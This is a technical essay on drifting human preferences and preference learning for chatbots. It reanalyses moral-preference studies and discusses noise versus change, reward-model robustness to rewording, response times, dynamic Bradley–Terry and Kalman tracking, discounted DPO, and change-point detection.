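*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the smaller study that came before this one, did include a simulated baseline. It analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another, over up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons. The researchers fitted a model to each session and had it predict every possible comparison, 6,561 in the first experiment and 5.76 million in the second. They also simulated a participant who follows a fixed rule. In the second experiment, the rule gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, then breaks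 ties by the number of elderly dependants, and so on down the list. Average agreement between models was as follows:

| Models compared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Simulated rule-follower, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The rule-follower is perfectly consistent, yet its models still disagree on more than 11% of comparisons because 60 answers are too few to recover the rule. The real participants' models agreed less often, by another seven to nine points, and the researchers take this as evidence that people changed how they decided from session to session. But real people, unlike the rule-follower, also hesitate and click the wrong button. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the second experiment gave the same answers to all six repeated comparisons every time. Ordinary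 noise could account for some or all of the remaining gap.

The table also understates how much people agree with themselves. The researchers were surprised that participants agreed with themselves only about six points more than with one another. But the comparison between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while the comparison of each person with herself used models fitted to single sessions of 60 answers. In the rough calculation above, increasing the number of answers from 60 to 600 raises the noisier person's agreement with herself from 82% to 94%.

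### Building a better baseline

A fair baseline needs a simulated person who makes as many slips as the real one but never changes. A developer could build one for each participant in four steps:

1. Fit a single model to her answers from all sessions, so that its weights can't change over time.
2. Adjust the amount of noise until the simulated answers to comparisons repeated within a session match each other as often as her real ones do. This step is necessary because a model fitted to a few hundred answers tends to be too confident, which would make the simulated person too consistent.
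3. Simulate answers to exactly the comparisons she saw, session by session.
4. Fit session models to the simulated answers, calculate the same measures, and repeat the whole simulation perhaps 1,000 times.

If fewer than 5% of the simulations give a model stability as low as a participant's real one, noise is unlikely to explain it. But among 404 people, about 20 would fall below that line by chance. For the second step, the kidney study provides between 18 and 30 within-session repeats per person. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make the simulated noise too low.

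A simpler baseline requires no model of how people choose. The developer randomly shuffles a person's answers to the non-repeated comparisons among her sessions, then refits the session models. Shuffling preserves the noise in her answers but removes any connection with time, so if something about her varied from day to day, the models from her real sessions should differ more than those from the shuffled ones. That variation could be a passing mood. To show lasting change, the differences would also have to grow with the time between sessions.

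The same comparisons came up both within and between sessions, so the most direct test is to compare repeat answers after short and long delays. Keswani and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could run all three checks.

### Which findings hold up

The safest results are those that don't depend on a fitted model. People departed from their usual choices 6–20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. We can't rely on the three mechanisms or the rise in model shift without a baseline.

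Trends over time are more informative than levels, because noise that stays constant can't produce a trend. The weak decline in model stability as sessions get further apart is therefore some evidence of real change. However, the longest gaps always include the first session, when people are still getting used to the task, and an unusual first session could produce the same decline. Repeating the analysis without that session would help check this. Similarly, entropy may have fallen among people with stable answers because they simplified their decisions, or only because they made fewer slips, which left less accidental weight on features that don't matter to them.

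The most useful trend for a developer is in prediction errors. Keswani and colleagues trained the Bradley–Terry network on one session and tested it on the later ones. For the least stable group, errors rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training in three of four cases, but the increase was modest. For models trained on the first session, the regression gives an error rate of about 27% after 10 comparisons and 31% after 240, assuming it uses natural logarithms. For the most stable group, the rate rises from about 15% to 17%.

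The statistical evidence is probably weaker than it looks. The regression contains 28,219 observations, each an average of the errors over ten consecutive comparisons. Even if all 404 people had completed every session, there would be at most 9,696 non-overlapping batches of ten, so the batches must overlap. Neighbouring batches can share nine of their ten answers, which makes the sample seem about ten times as large as it is. Correcting for this would reduce the largest t-value from 7.2 to roughly 2.3.

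Rising errors could also come from growing carelessness, in which case there would be no changed preference and no need to decide which session an AI system should follow. A model trained on the fourth session can only be tested on the fifth, so its errors rose within a single sitting of about 22 minutes, which sounds more like fatigue than a change of values. Training a model on the last session and testing it on the earlier ones could help distinguish the two explanations. If preferences changed, errors should increase as the test goes further back, whereas if people only became careless, their early answers should be easier to predict than their late ones.

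### When the reward model is unsure

The models in these studies are small, and each describes one person. Reward models for chatbots are large neural networks trained on many people's labels. If a developer trains the same network twice on the same labels from different random starting points, the two versions can predict different preferences for the same pair of answers. A change in a predicted preference may therefore come from the random starting point rather than from a change in the person.

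Developers can measure this by training several versions of the model, called an ensemble, and comparing their predictions. Suppose one version gives the long answer a 0.9 chance of being chosen and another gives it 0.1. Each version is fairly confident, and at least one of them is wrong. Their average is 0.5, but it would also be 0.5 if both versions agreed that the choice was a toss-up, so the average alone doesn't show whether they disagree.

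Entropy separates the two. For a choice between two answers with a predicted chance p, it is:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 0 when the choice is certain. The part of the uncertainty that comes from the models is then:

model disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

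This gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the versions that predict 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the two that predict 0.5. More labels on similar pairs should reduce the 0.53, but they won't make a real toss-up more predictable. Versions trained on the same labels can make the same mistake, so a result of zero doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

The developer can also use this approach to check session models, by drawing random samples, with replacement, from the woman's 60 answers in March and fitting a model to each sample. If two of these March models disagree about as often as the original March and June models do, there is no reason to think she changed.

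### One person wavering or two groups of people

Even when every version of a reward model predicts 0.5, each of 100 annotators may be undecided, or 50 of them may always prefer the long answer and 50 the short one. These are the two readings of the Bradley–Terry formula again, and one label from each person isn't enough to distinguish them. If the annotators answer again, the undecided ones repeat their first answer half the time and the firm ones repeat it every time.

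Most real cases lie in between, and a simple formula covers them. Let each person have her own fixed chance of picking A. If repeated answers are independent, then:

variance of that chance between people = (agreement with oneself − agreement with others) / 2

If half the annotators pick A 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time, an annotator asked twice gives the same answer 68% of the time, and agrees with a random other annotator 50% of the time. Half the gap between those two rates is the variance in annotators' probabilities of picking A. Here it is 0.18/2, or 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. The variance is zero if everyone is undecided, and its maximum is 0.25, when the group splits evenly into two firm camps. A developer who finds a high variance could build different models for different people, which would be useless if everyone were undecided.

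### Reward models that react to wording

A reward model can also change its ranking when somebody rewords the answers without changing their meaning. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes reWordBench, a benchmark that applies 28 kinds of edit to test whether reward models still pick the right answer. Even minor edits that preserve the meaning can greatly reduce accuracy.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) deliberately searched for such failures. For each pair of answers that a reward model ranked correctly, the researchers found the five positions in each answer that most affected its score, then asked GPT-4o to reword the text there without changing its meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the ranking flipped. On a set of harmlessness comparisons, they reversed 31% to 53% of the correct rankings, depending on the reward model.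 Two of the four models were among the leaders on a standard benchmark.

These figures measure how often a determined search finds a rewording that reverses a ranking. An ordinary paraphrase would reverse a smaller share. Some of the rewordings may also have changed how a reader would feel about the answer. In one example, a person says that getting drunk makes them feel better, and the good answer begins by saying that alcohol seems to be a way of calming down. An annotator might well prefer that to the reworded version, which opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the person's "go-to".

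The researchers also appended a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one, which reversed 27–76% of the correct harmlessness rankings. This is harder to call just a change of wording, since a warning that an answer may be harmful is new information to a reader who believes it.

A classifier detected reworded pairs using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. For one of the leading models, the classifier was right in 95% of cases, compared with 51% when it used the raw activity. When Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, accuracy fell to 73%, so the classifier had probably learned some of GPT-4o's style as well as signs of instability.

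*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that wording also affects models that watch a robot and judge whether it has carried out an instruction. The paper measured how often their verdicts were contradictory, with lower scores being better. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model, scored 0.153 when the instruction used different words, 0.204 when it had a different sentence structure, and 0.300 when it switched between describing the action and describing the goal. A much smaller model built to judge robots scored 0.034 when the instruction used different words. The paper also found that accuracy and robustness are separate qualities, so a model can be right on average and still contradict itself when the wording changes.

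A change in a person's predicted preferences could come from the wording of the answers rather than from the person. Suppose a reward model predicts that a woman liked a long answer in March and dislikes a similar one in June. A few different words could have caused the change. A developer can check by having the reward model score several paraphrases of each answer and asking the woman to choose between some of the reworded pairs. If her choice stays the same but the reward model reverses its ranking, the instability is in the reward model.

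### What response times add

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that cognitive experiments have documented this relationship and that drift-diffusion models describe it mathematically. In these models, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a boundary for one of them. "Drift" means the average speed at which the evidence builds up, not a change in preference. A stronger preference produces faster drift, so the evidence usually reaches a boundary sooner.

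Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a version that gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry model. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then:

gap = average choice / (2 × average response time)

Time is in the model's own units, in which a toss-up takes 0.25 on average. Someone who picks A 80% of the time has an average choice of 0.6 and takes 0.216 on average, which gives a gap of 1.39, the same as the Bradley–Terry formula gives. That is only 13% less time than someone with no preference takes, while someone who picks A 99% of the time takes 57% less. Individual times also vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 82% of the mean for a toss-up, so a single quick answer is weak evidence of a strong preference.

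Response times can be a useful signal when averaged over many answers. Sun, Xu and Wei tested them on food choices by 42 people. They gave a GPT-2 model 16 choices by a person it had not seen in training and had it predict that person's other choices. Accuracy was 63.1% from the choices alone and 70.5% with response times. With four example choices, response times raised accuracy only from 58.1% to 60.5%. In simulations, they helped with unfamiliar kinds of people but slightly reduced accuracy for familiar ones.

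Response times also qualify the point about single labels, because undecided people should answer slowly and two firm camps should answer quickly. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that response times can reveal a group's average preference even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. Choices alone can get the average wrong. Suppose six people have a gap of +2 in favour of the long answer and four have a gap of −4. The group will pick the long answer about 54% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices will estimate a small gap in its favour, even though the average gap is −0.4.

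Their method gives quick answers more weight than slow ones, using a formula that makes the expected result equal to the true average. They tested whether it could recover a group's average weights for money and delay from 13,793 anonymous choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and $10 later. On a scale where 1 means the right ratio between the two weights, their estimate scored about 0.998, against 0.993–0.994 for the Bradley–Terry model. The practical gain is modest because the Bradley–Terry score was already so high.

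The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, the amount of evidence they require before choosing. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that this may vary between annotators and over time. A careless annotator who halves her boundary answers much faster and contradicts herself more often. Because the formula above assumes the normal boundary, it overstates how strong her preference is, giving a gap twice as large as her real one.

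The kidney experiments contain both kinds of quick answer. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, people took 9.1–10.0 seconds on average when they made their usual choice in a controversial case and 11.4–13.7 seconds when they departed from it, as the theory predicts. But in the later study, the people with the least stable answers and models answered faster than the group whose answers varied but whose models did not.

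Response times are harder to interpret in chatbot comparisons, because an annotator may spend a minute reading two long answers and only a few seconds deciding between them. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, according to Echenique and colleagues, although doing so would take almost no effort. Developers who start recording them should time the decision separately from the reading where possible, and repeat some comparisons. A fast annotator probably has strong preferences if her repeated choices agree, and is probably not taking much care if they often conflict.

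## Updating a preference model when preferences drift

Fitting a separate model to each session leaves only a few dozen noisy answers per model. A developer can instead fit one model to a person's whole record and let its scores move. The dynamic Bradley–Terry model does this by making each score depend on the time, t:

P(A over B at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA(t) − rB(t))))

In the dynamic Bradley-Terry model, if a woman's score for long answers exceeds her score for short ones by 1.4 in March but only 0.4 in June, her chance of choosing the long answer falls from 80% to 60%. Early applications of the model were in sport, where teams get better and worse. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) traces the model to 1994 work by Fahrmeir and Tutz and notes that the Glicko rating system, used in chess, is based on a Bayesian version.

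The formula does not limit how fast the scores can change. A developer who let them change freely could explain every answer as a new preference, so all practical methods assume that answers given close together in time reflect similar preferences.

### Three ways to follow a moving score

The simplest method is a sliding window. *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model* (2021) estimates the scores at a given moment from comparisons made near it, because there are usually too few at any single moment to rank everything. A live system has only past answers, so it uses just the most recent ones.

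The best window length depends on how noisy the answers are and how fast the preference changes. Suppose each of the woman's answers is a score for how much she likes detail, with a noise variance of 1, and her preference changes between answers by a random step with a variance of 0.01. If the developer averages her last five scores, the expected squared error is 0.21, nearly all from noise. If the developer averages the last 100, it is 0.34, nearly all from outdated answers. The best window is about 17 scores, with an error of 0.11.

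Exponential discounting replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. An answer that is k steps old gets a weight of γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, an answer loses half its weight in about 14 steps, and the weighted average is never more precise than a plain average of 39 answers, however many the woman has given.

The third method is a state-space model, which treats the preference as a hidden quantity that takes a random step between answers. The developer keeps an estimate of the preference and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. If the steps and the noise follow normal distributions, the best way to update both is the Kalman filter, which Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, use to study how people and animals learn:

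learning rate = (uncertainty + volatility) / (uncertainty + volatility + noise)

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (answer − old estimate)

new uncertainty = (1 − learning rate) × (uncertainty + volatility)

Take a starting estimate of 0 with an uncertainty of 1, and the same noise and volatility as before. If the woman's first score is 2, the learning rate is 1.01/2.01, or 0.50. The estimate moves to 1.0 and the uncertainty falls to 0.50. Her second score gets a learning rate of 0.34. The rate keeps falling because the developer is learning about her, even if she has known her own taste all along. It eventually levels off at a value that depends on the ratio of volatility to noise:

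| Noise | Volatility | Learning rate after many answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Once the learning rate has levelled off, the filter is the same as exponential discounting with γ equal to 1 minus that rate. A γ of 0.95 therefore suits the person in the bottom row but is much too slow for the one in the middle. The two methods differ when answers arrive irregularly. If the woman in the top row stays away for 50 steps, her preference may have changed, so the filter's uncertainty rises by about 0.5 and her first answer on returning gets a learning rate of 0.37 instead of 0.10. Annotators often work in bursts, but the methods in *A Spectral Approach* and *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) both assume that comparisons are spread evenly over time.

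Real comparisons produce a choice instead of a score. A choice between two nearly equal answers gives the developer about as much information on the gap as a score with a noise variance of 4, and a choice between less evenly matched answers gives her less. The exact Kalman formulas no longer apply, but good approximations exist. Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, tracks the share of defective items from a factory by modeling its log-odds as a random walk. A Bradley–Terry gap would move the same way. The method simulates thousands of possible paths and gives more weight to those that fit the data. In a test problem with a known exact solution, the probabilities estimated from 5,000 paths were within 0.007 of the exact values 95% of the time.

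A random walk may still be the wrong description of how someone's preferences change, and the Bradley–Terry formula may also be wrong. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) makes fewer assumptions about that change and aims for guarantees that hold even if the formula did not generate the data.

### Telling noise from volatility

A developer rarely knows the noise or the volatility in advance. Both make a person's answers vary more, but the learning rate should be higher when volatility is high and lower when noise is high.

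Piray and Daw distinguish volatility from noise by comparing consecutive answers. A preference that has moved stays near its new position, so volatility makes consecutive answers more alike, while noise makes them less alike because a slip on Monday doesn't affect Tuesday's answer.

The same idea provides a check on a model that is already running. When the learning rate is too low, the predictions lag behind the person and miss in the same direction several times in a row. When it is too high, each slip drags the estimate away, and the next error tends to go the other way. At the right rate, successive errors are uncorrelated. For the random-walk model, the correlations are:

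| True noise | True volatility | Right rate | Rate used | Correlation of successive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.10 | +0.74 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.62 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

A correlation of +0.74 would be noticeable within about ten answers, and one of −0.30 within about 45. But the −0.04 in the bottom row, where the learning rate is twice what it should be, would take about 2,700. One person's record is therefore enough to detect a badly wrong rate but not to fine-tune a roughly right one, though a roughly right rate also does little damage.

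In simulations, Piray and Daw estimated volatility and noise together and recovered the differences between high and low levels of each. When they removed one of the two from the model, the model wrongly attributed the variation it caused to the other. Developers may be tempted to fix the noise at one value for everybody and estimate only the volatility. A careless annotator would then look like someone whose tastes change quickly, and the system would give her latest click more weight.

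Piray and Daw used this kind of shortcut themselves in an earlier paper, *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (2020). Their filter learns the volatility from its own errors, with a second updating rule beside the usual one, but it takes the noise as known. It is simple and useful where repeated comparisons within a session already provide an estimate of the noise. Without such an estimate, single choices are especially hard to interpret. If someone picks the long answer 60% of the time, that percentage alone determines the variance of her answers, so the variance provides no separate evidence about noise. That evidence has to come from how her answers cluster over time.

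People also have to distinguish change from noise when they learn from experience, and the evidence on how well they do it is mixed. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) had 2,532 people catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements created volatility and the wind created noise. On average, people adjusted faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger. But 349 of them clearly adjusted faster in strong wind, as if they mistook noise for change, and 315 made the opposite mistake. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports another experiment, in which people responded to volatility but showed no overall response to noise, and even learned faster from noisy outcomes when volatility was low.

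An annotator who is still learning her own taste could make this mistake too. If one badly written training plan convinces her that she dislikes plans, her preference has changed, but only because of noise. A developer who measures high volatility in her answers would be right about the answers, but she may return to her old view after a few good plans.

### Discounting old labels in chatbot training

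Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on human choices without a separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the chatbot is to give it than a reference version of the chatbot is. Keswani and colleagues point out that DPO still assumes preferences are stable, even without the separate reward model.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add exponential discounting to this method and call the result non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). Its training loss is:

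loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

Here T is the present, t is when the person gave the label, and h is the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, so σ(h) is the probability the model assigns to the person's choice. If γ is 0.95 and the present is step 101, a label from step 100 has full weight, one from step 51 has 8% of that weight, and one from step 1 has 0.6%. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO. The method is designed to fit people's current preferences and doesn't address whether those should take priority.

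The theory behind the method assumes a limit, B, on how far preferences move in total. They may creep along or jump all at once, as long as the steps add up to no more than B. The developer has to know B, and every period has to contain some labels. The proof also covers only chatbots that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. For d features, it sets the discount at:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

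More drift calls for a smaller γ and faster forgetting. With this choice, the reward lost at time T, compared with the best possible chatbot, is at most about:

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of labels, leaving out constants and logarithms. (Regret bounds in bandit research usually concern a system that also chooses which options to query.) With B fixed, a developer needs 16 times as many labels to halve this bound, whereas four times as many would do at the n^(−1/2) rate that Son and colleagues cite for standard methods with unchanging rewards. And B may not stay fixed. If preferences keep drifting at a steady pace while labels arrive at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to n and the bound gets larger as data accumulate. The guarantee is therefore most useful when drift slows down or stops.

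The simplest experiment used 20 labels per step. Artificial preferences stayed the same for 33 steps, changed gradually for the next 33, and then stayed the same until step 100. For this path, B is about 3.1, and the formula gives a γ of 0.94. The exact value hardly mattered, since accuracy on new comparisons stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. A window of 33 steps, which exactly covered the final stable period, did about as well but took longer to train. Wider windows did worse because they included conflicting labels.

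Son and colleagues then trained Llama 2, an open-weight chatbot model with 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of simulated drift. In one, survey opinions shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt, so that the model could infer the trend, made no meaningful difference.

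In another experiment, one reward model supplied the labels up to step 51, 66 or 81, and a different one supplied the rest. When the change came late and the reward models disagreed on most of the labels, NS-DPO was ahead by as much as 20% because it gives recent labels more weight. After a change at step 81, only 20% of the labels reflect the new preferences, but discounting at 0.95 raises their share of the total weight to 65%. The two methods did equally well when the reward models disagreed on at most 70% of the labels, and also when nothing changed. Son and colleagues describe NS-DPO's accuracy in the hardest cases only as above 50%, where 50% is the accuracy expected from guessing.

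In the third kind of drift, the labels shifted from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by more than 10% when this shift was gradual. For sudden shifts, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, which gives 0.76 for a change at step 81 and 0.91 for one at step 51. Developers with real data wouldn't know this date, and finding it is a harder problem than discounting old data. These results therefore show how well discounting works when the date is already known.

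These experiments simulated drift by switching between reward models or between national groups, so no annotator changed their mind, and every label in a dataset followed the same schedule. Real annotators change at different times and in different directions, or not at all, and some of their changed answers are only mistakes. The experiments show that discounting old labels helps when those labels are wrong and recent ones are right, but they don't measure how often that happens in practice.

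### Separate rates for separate regions

A single γ discounts old labels at the same rate on every topic. With γ = 0.95, a label that is 60 steps old keeps less than 5% of its weight. That may be sensible for how warmly the woman wants a chatbot to talk, if she is still making up her mind. But if she has wanted the same amount of detail in medical explanations for years, the developer loses good evidence by discounting her old labels on that topic.

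Discounting hurts estimates most on topics that come up rarely. If an annotator answers a medical comparison only once every ten steps, her discounted record on medical comparisons is worth about four answers, however long she has been annotating. Son and colleagues found no loss from discounting when preferences were stable, but they had 10,000 labels. With a discount factor of 0.95, these were still worth nearly 4,000 equally weighted labels, more than any single annotator can provide.

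The solution is to give each region its own noise and volatility and derive the learning rate from them. Suppose the noise variance of a single choice is 4 for both medical detail and warmth, but volatility is 0.0001 for medical detail and 0.04 for warmth. The learning rates are then 0.005 and 0.10. After 60 more answers in the same region, an old label about medical detail keeps 74% of its weight, while one about warmth keeps 0.2%. In the NS-DPO loss, each region would get its own γ.

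To estimate these rates, the developer needs dated labels that identify the annotator and the region, with several answers per session across many sessions. The developer should also fix the region boundaries before looking for changes, because anyone who searches enough groupings will find one whose preferences seem to have changed.

Partial pooling works here as it does for repeat agreement. About 30 answers each from a hundred annotators are enough to spot a regional rate that is wrong by a factor of two. An individual's rate should move away from the regional one only if her errors are clearly correlated.

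To test whether separate rates are worth the trouble, the developer predicts each answer using only earlier ones, once with regional rates and once with a single rate, and compares the probabilities each version assigned to the answers people actually gave. This comparison should use annotators whose answers were not used to set the rates. It should also be made separately for each region, since training a neural network on new labels about warmth can change its predictions about medical detail.

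### Detecting a sudden change

Updating a preference model at a constant rate works badly when preferences change suddenly. With a learning rate of 0.10, the model needs 22 answers to cover 90% of the distance to a new preference. A higher rate would be quicker, but would make the model overreact to noise the rest of the time. Change-point detection keeps the learning rate low and tests for evidence that an abrupt change has made the old answers obsolete.

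The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and never lets it fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + log(chance of this answer after a change / chance before))

Suppose the woman picks long answers 80% of the time, and the developer wants to know if this has fallen to 20%. Each short answer adds log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to the total, and each long one takes 1.39 away. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, which here amounts to a certain number of short answers in excess of long ones:

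| Excess short answers needed | Average answers before a false alarm | Average answers needed to detect a change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 560 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 2,265 | 7.8 |

Each extra short answer makes false alarms about four times rarer and adds less than two answers to the delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the general rule that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) adds that no other method with as few false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. That guarantee assumes the developer knows the chances before and after the change.

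The delay also depends on how much information each answer carries about the change. For choices between two options, *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) gives this as:

information = p₁ × log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of one of the answers before and after the change. A move from 80% to 20% gives 0.83 per answer. A move from 60% to 40% gives only 0.08, and detecting it takes about 35 answers if the developer accepts a false alarm every 500 or so. Weak preferences can thus reverse without anyone noticing for a long time, though a personal assistant also loses less by getting them wrong.

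False alarms add up when a developer monitors many people. With 1,000 annotators who each answer one comparison a week in each of five regions, a threshold of four excess answers produces about nine false alarms every week. Deleting someone's old labels whenever an alarm goes off would be a mistake. Repeating a few comparisons on another day would take little effort and would catch many of the false alarms.

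Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid a simple yes-or-no alarm by calculating the probability of every possible date for the last change. After each new answer, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. For each possible date, predict the new answer using only the answers given since then.
2. Raise the probability of the dates that predicted it well and lower the others.
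3. Set aside some probability for a change having just happened, according to how often changes are expected.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the woman has picked the long answer 20 times in a row and then starts picking the short one. The developer expects a change about once in 100 answers and, after a change, considers any rate of choosing long answers equally likely. If the only possible explanations are that nothing has changed and that her preference changed just before the first short answer, the probability of a change is 10% after one short answer, 46% after two and 84% after three. The full algorithm weighs all the other possible dates for the change in the same way. It averages its predictions over the dates, so the old labels gradually lose influence as evidence of a change builds up.

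This method assumes that the preference after a change has nothing to do with the one before. That is wrong for someone who stops wanting long answers during a busy month and then wants them again. For such cases, Ross calculates the probability that a process is currently in its normal state, whether or not it has left that state before. In simulations, a machine's failures suddenly became four times as frequent and later returned to normal. With a threshold set to give about one false alarm in 200 observations, Ross's method took an average of 6.6 observations to detect the increase and 4.6 to detect the recovery.

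In Ross's other tests, when the failure rate rose gradually, the alarm came about 23 observations after the rise began, by which time the rate had more than doubled. With a poor initial guess and only 5 observations of normal operation instead of 50, the delay in detecting a sudden change rose from 7 observations to 17. When the method was set up to look for an increase but failures became rarer, it missed the first change 77% of the time. A developer who expects people to tire of long answers could similarly miss those who start to want more detail.

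Ross also suggests checking whether a drifting quantity is still within an acceptable range, since not every detectable change requires action. For a chatbot, the natural boundary is a gap of zero, where the woman begins to prefer the other answer. A fall from 2.0 to 1.5 would matter much less, even if the developer were certain of it.

Recent work has mostly reduced the computation needed to detect changes. The exact Bayesian method must track one more possible change date with every answer, so each update takes longer than the last. Older shortcuts drop the least likely dates. Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026), in *Bagel*, instead merge neighbouring dates that imply similar preferences after the change, which keeps the time per update constant and still gives an approximate probability for every date. Their method can also detect a change in a trend and allow for regular cycles, such as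 an annotator's tiredness at the end of each week. It assumes normally distributed noise, though, so it would suit average scores per session better than single choices. *gridcp* (2026), a software package, checks only a selected set of dates, so its storage and computation grow with the logarithm of the number of observations. These savings would matter for an assistant with millions of users, but hardly matter for one annotator with 500 answers.

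Once a dataset is complete, a developer can look for changes by comparing the answers before and after each possible date. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (Li, Wang and Rinaldo, 2022) does this for Bradley–Terry scores that stay constant between sudden jumps. It proves that its method dates the jumps more accurately as data accumulate, at a rate that depends on the size and spacing of the jumps. However, a developer can learn only the date of a change from the choices, not its cause. If the woman suddenly starts picking short answers in June, she may have finished her first race, or her brother may have started using her account.

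## Inferring a changed preference from life events and conversation

Change-point methods have to wait for several new choices, but a personal assistant often learns of a likely cause of change before the user has made any. Suppose the woman from the running example has told her assistant that she likes demanding training plans. In June, while asking for help with an email, she mentions that she has torn a ligament, without saying anything about her plans. When she next asks for a plan, the assistant has to judge whether she still likes demanding ones and, if not, what she prefers now. Discounting labels by age won't help, because a preference she stated yesterday may be out of date and one she stated three years ago may still hold.

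### How often events change preferences

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected human data on this question before testing AI models on it. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys and gave 83,024 ratings. In each survey they rated the same 52 everyday preferences, such as for new restaurants or competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, then chose and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey they reported whether the experience had happened and rated those six preferences again.

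Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this criterion (95% interval 13.2–21.9%). In those events, an average of 2.6 ratings moved that far. Large moves therefore affected about 8% of the ratings (0.175 × 2.6/6), excluding events in which only one rating moved that far, even though participants had picked preferences they thought the event might affect. An assistant that heard about such an event and assumed a preference hadn't changed would usually be right.

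The 17.5% depends heavily on the size of move that counts:

| Smallest move counted | Events with two to five such moves |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

The one-point figure would be even higher if it included events after which all six ratings changed. Three points is a sensible threshold for a large change, but the data don't show that it is better than other thresholds.

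Li and colleagues also did not correct for measurement error. If random error alone gave each rating a 10% chance of moving three points or more, 11% of events would meet the criterion without any change in preferences. A 13% chance would produce the entire 17.5%. However, error of the same size for everyone doesn't fit the other rows of the table. If the errors were independent, roughly normal and large enough to explain the three-point row, about 70% of events would meet the criterion at two points and fewer than 2% at four. The large moves are therefore concentrated in some events. This could be because a minority of events changed people's preferences, or because a minority of participants answered carelessly. The 95% interval, which allows for several events coming from the same person, is about a quarter wider than it would be for 470 unrelated events, so some people probably moved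 their ratings more than others throughout the study.

Cancelled events could help separate these explanations. Participants rated the six preferences again whether or not the event took place, but Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of the estimate. If 12% of the cancelled events also met the criterion, for example, the events would account for only about 5.5 of the 17.5 percentage points. This control would be imperfect, since someone may cancel a trip because of an illness that also changes what they want. An event that nobody can plan or cancel avoids that problem. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) uses an Italian household survey that was under way when an earthquake struck on April 6, 2009, so its interviews measured people's patience immediately before and after the earthquake.

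The sample and the events also limit how far the 17.5% applies. Almost all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so they are especially relevant to research on annotators but a poor guide to the users of a personal assistant. Because they rate things for a living, they could also have answered more carefully than other people would, or more hastily. The events were new experiences planned for the next two weeks, which usually matter less than a serious illness or the loss of a job. Those larger events may change preferences more often.

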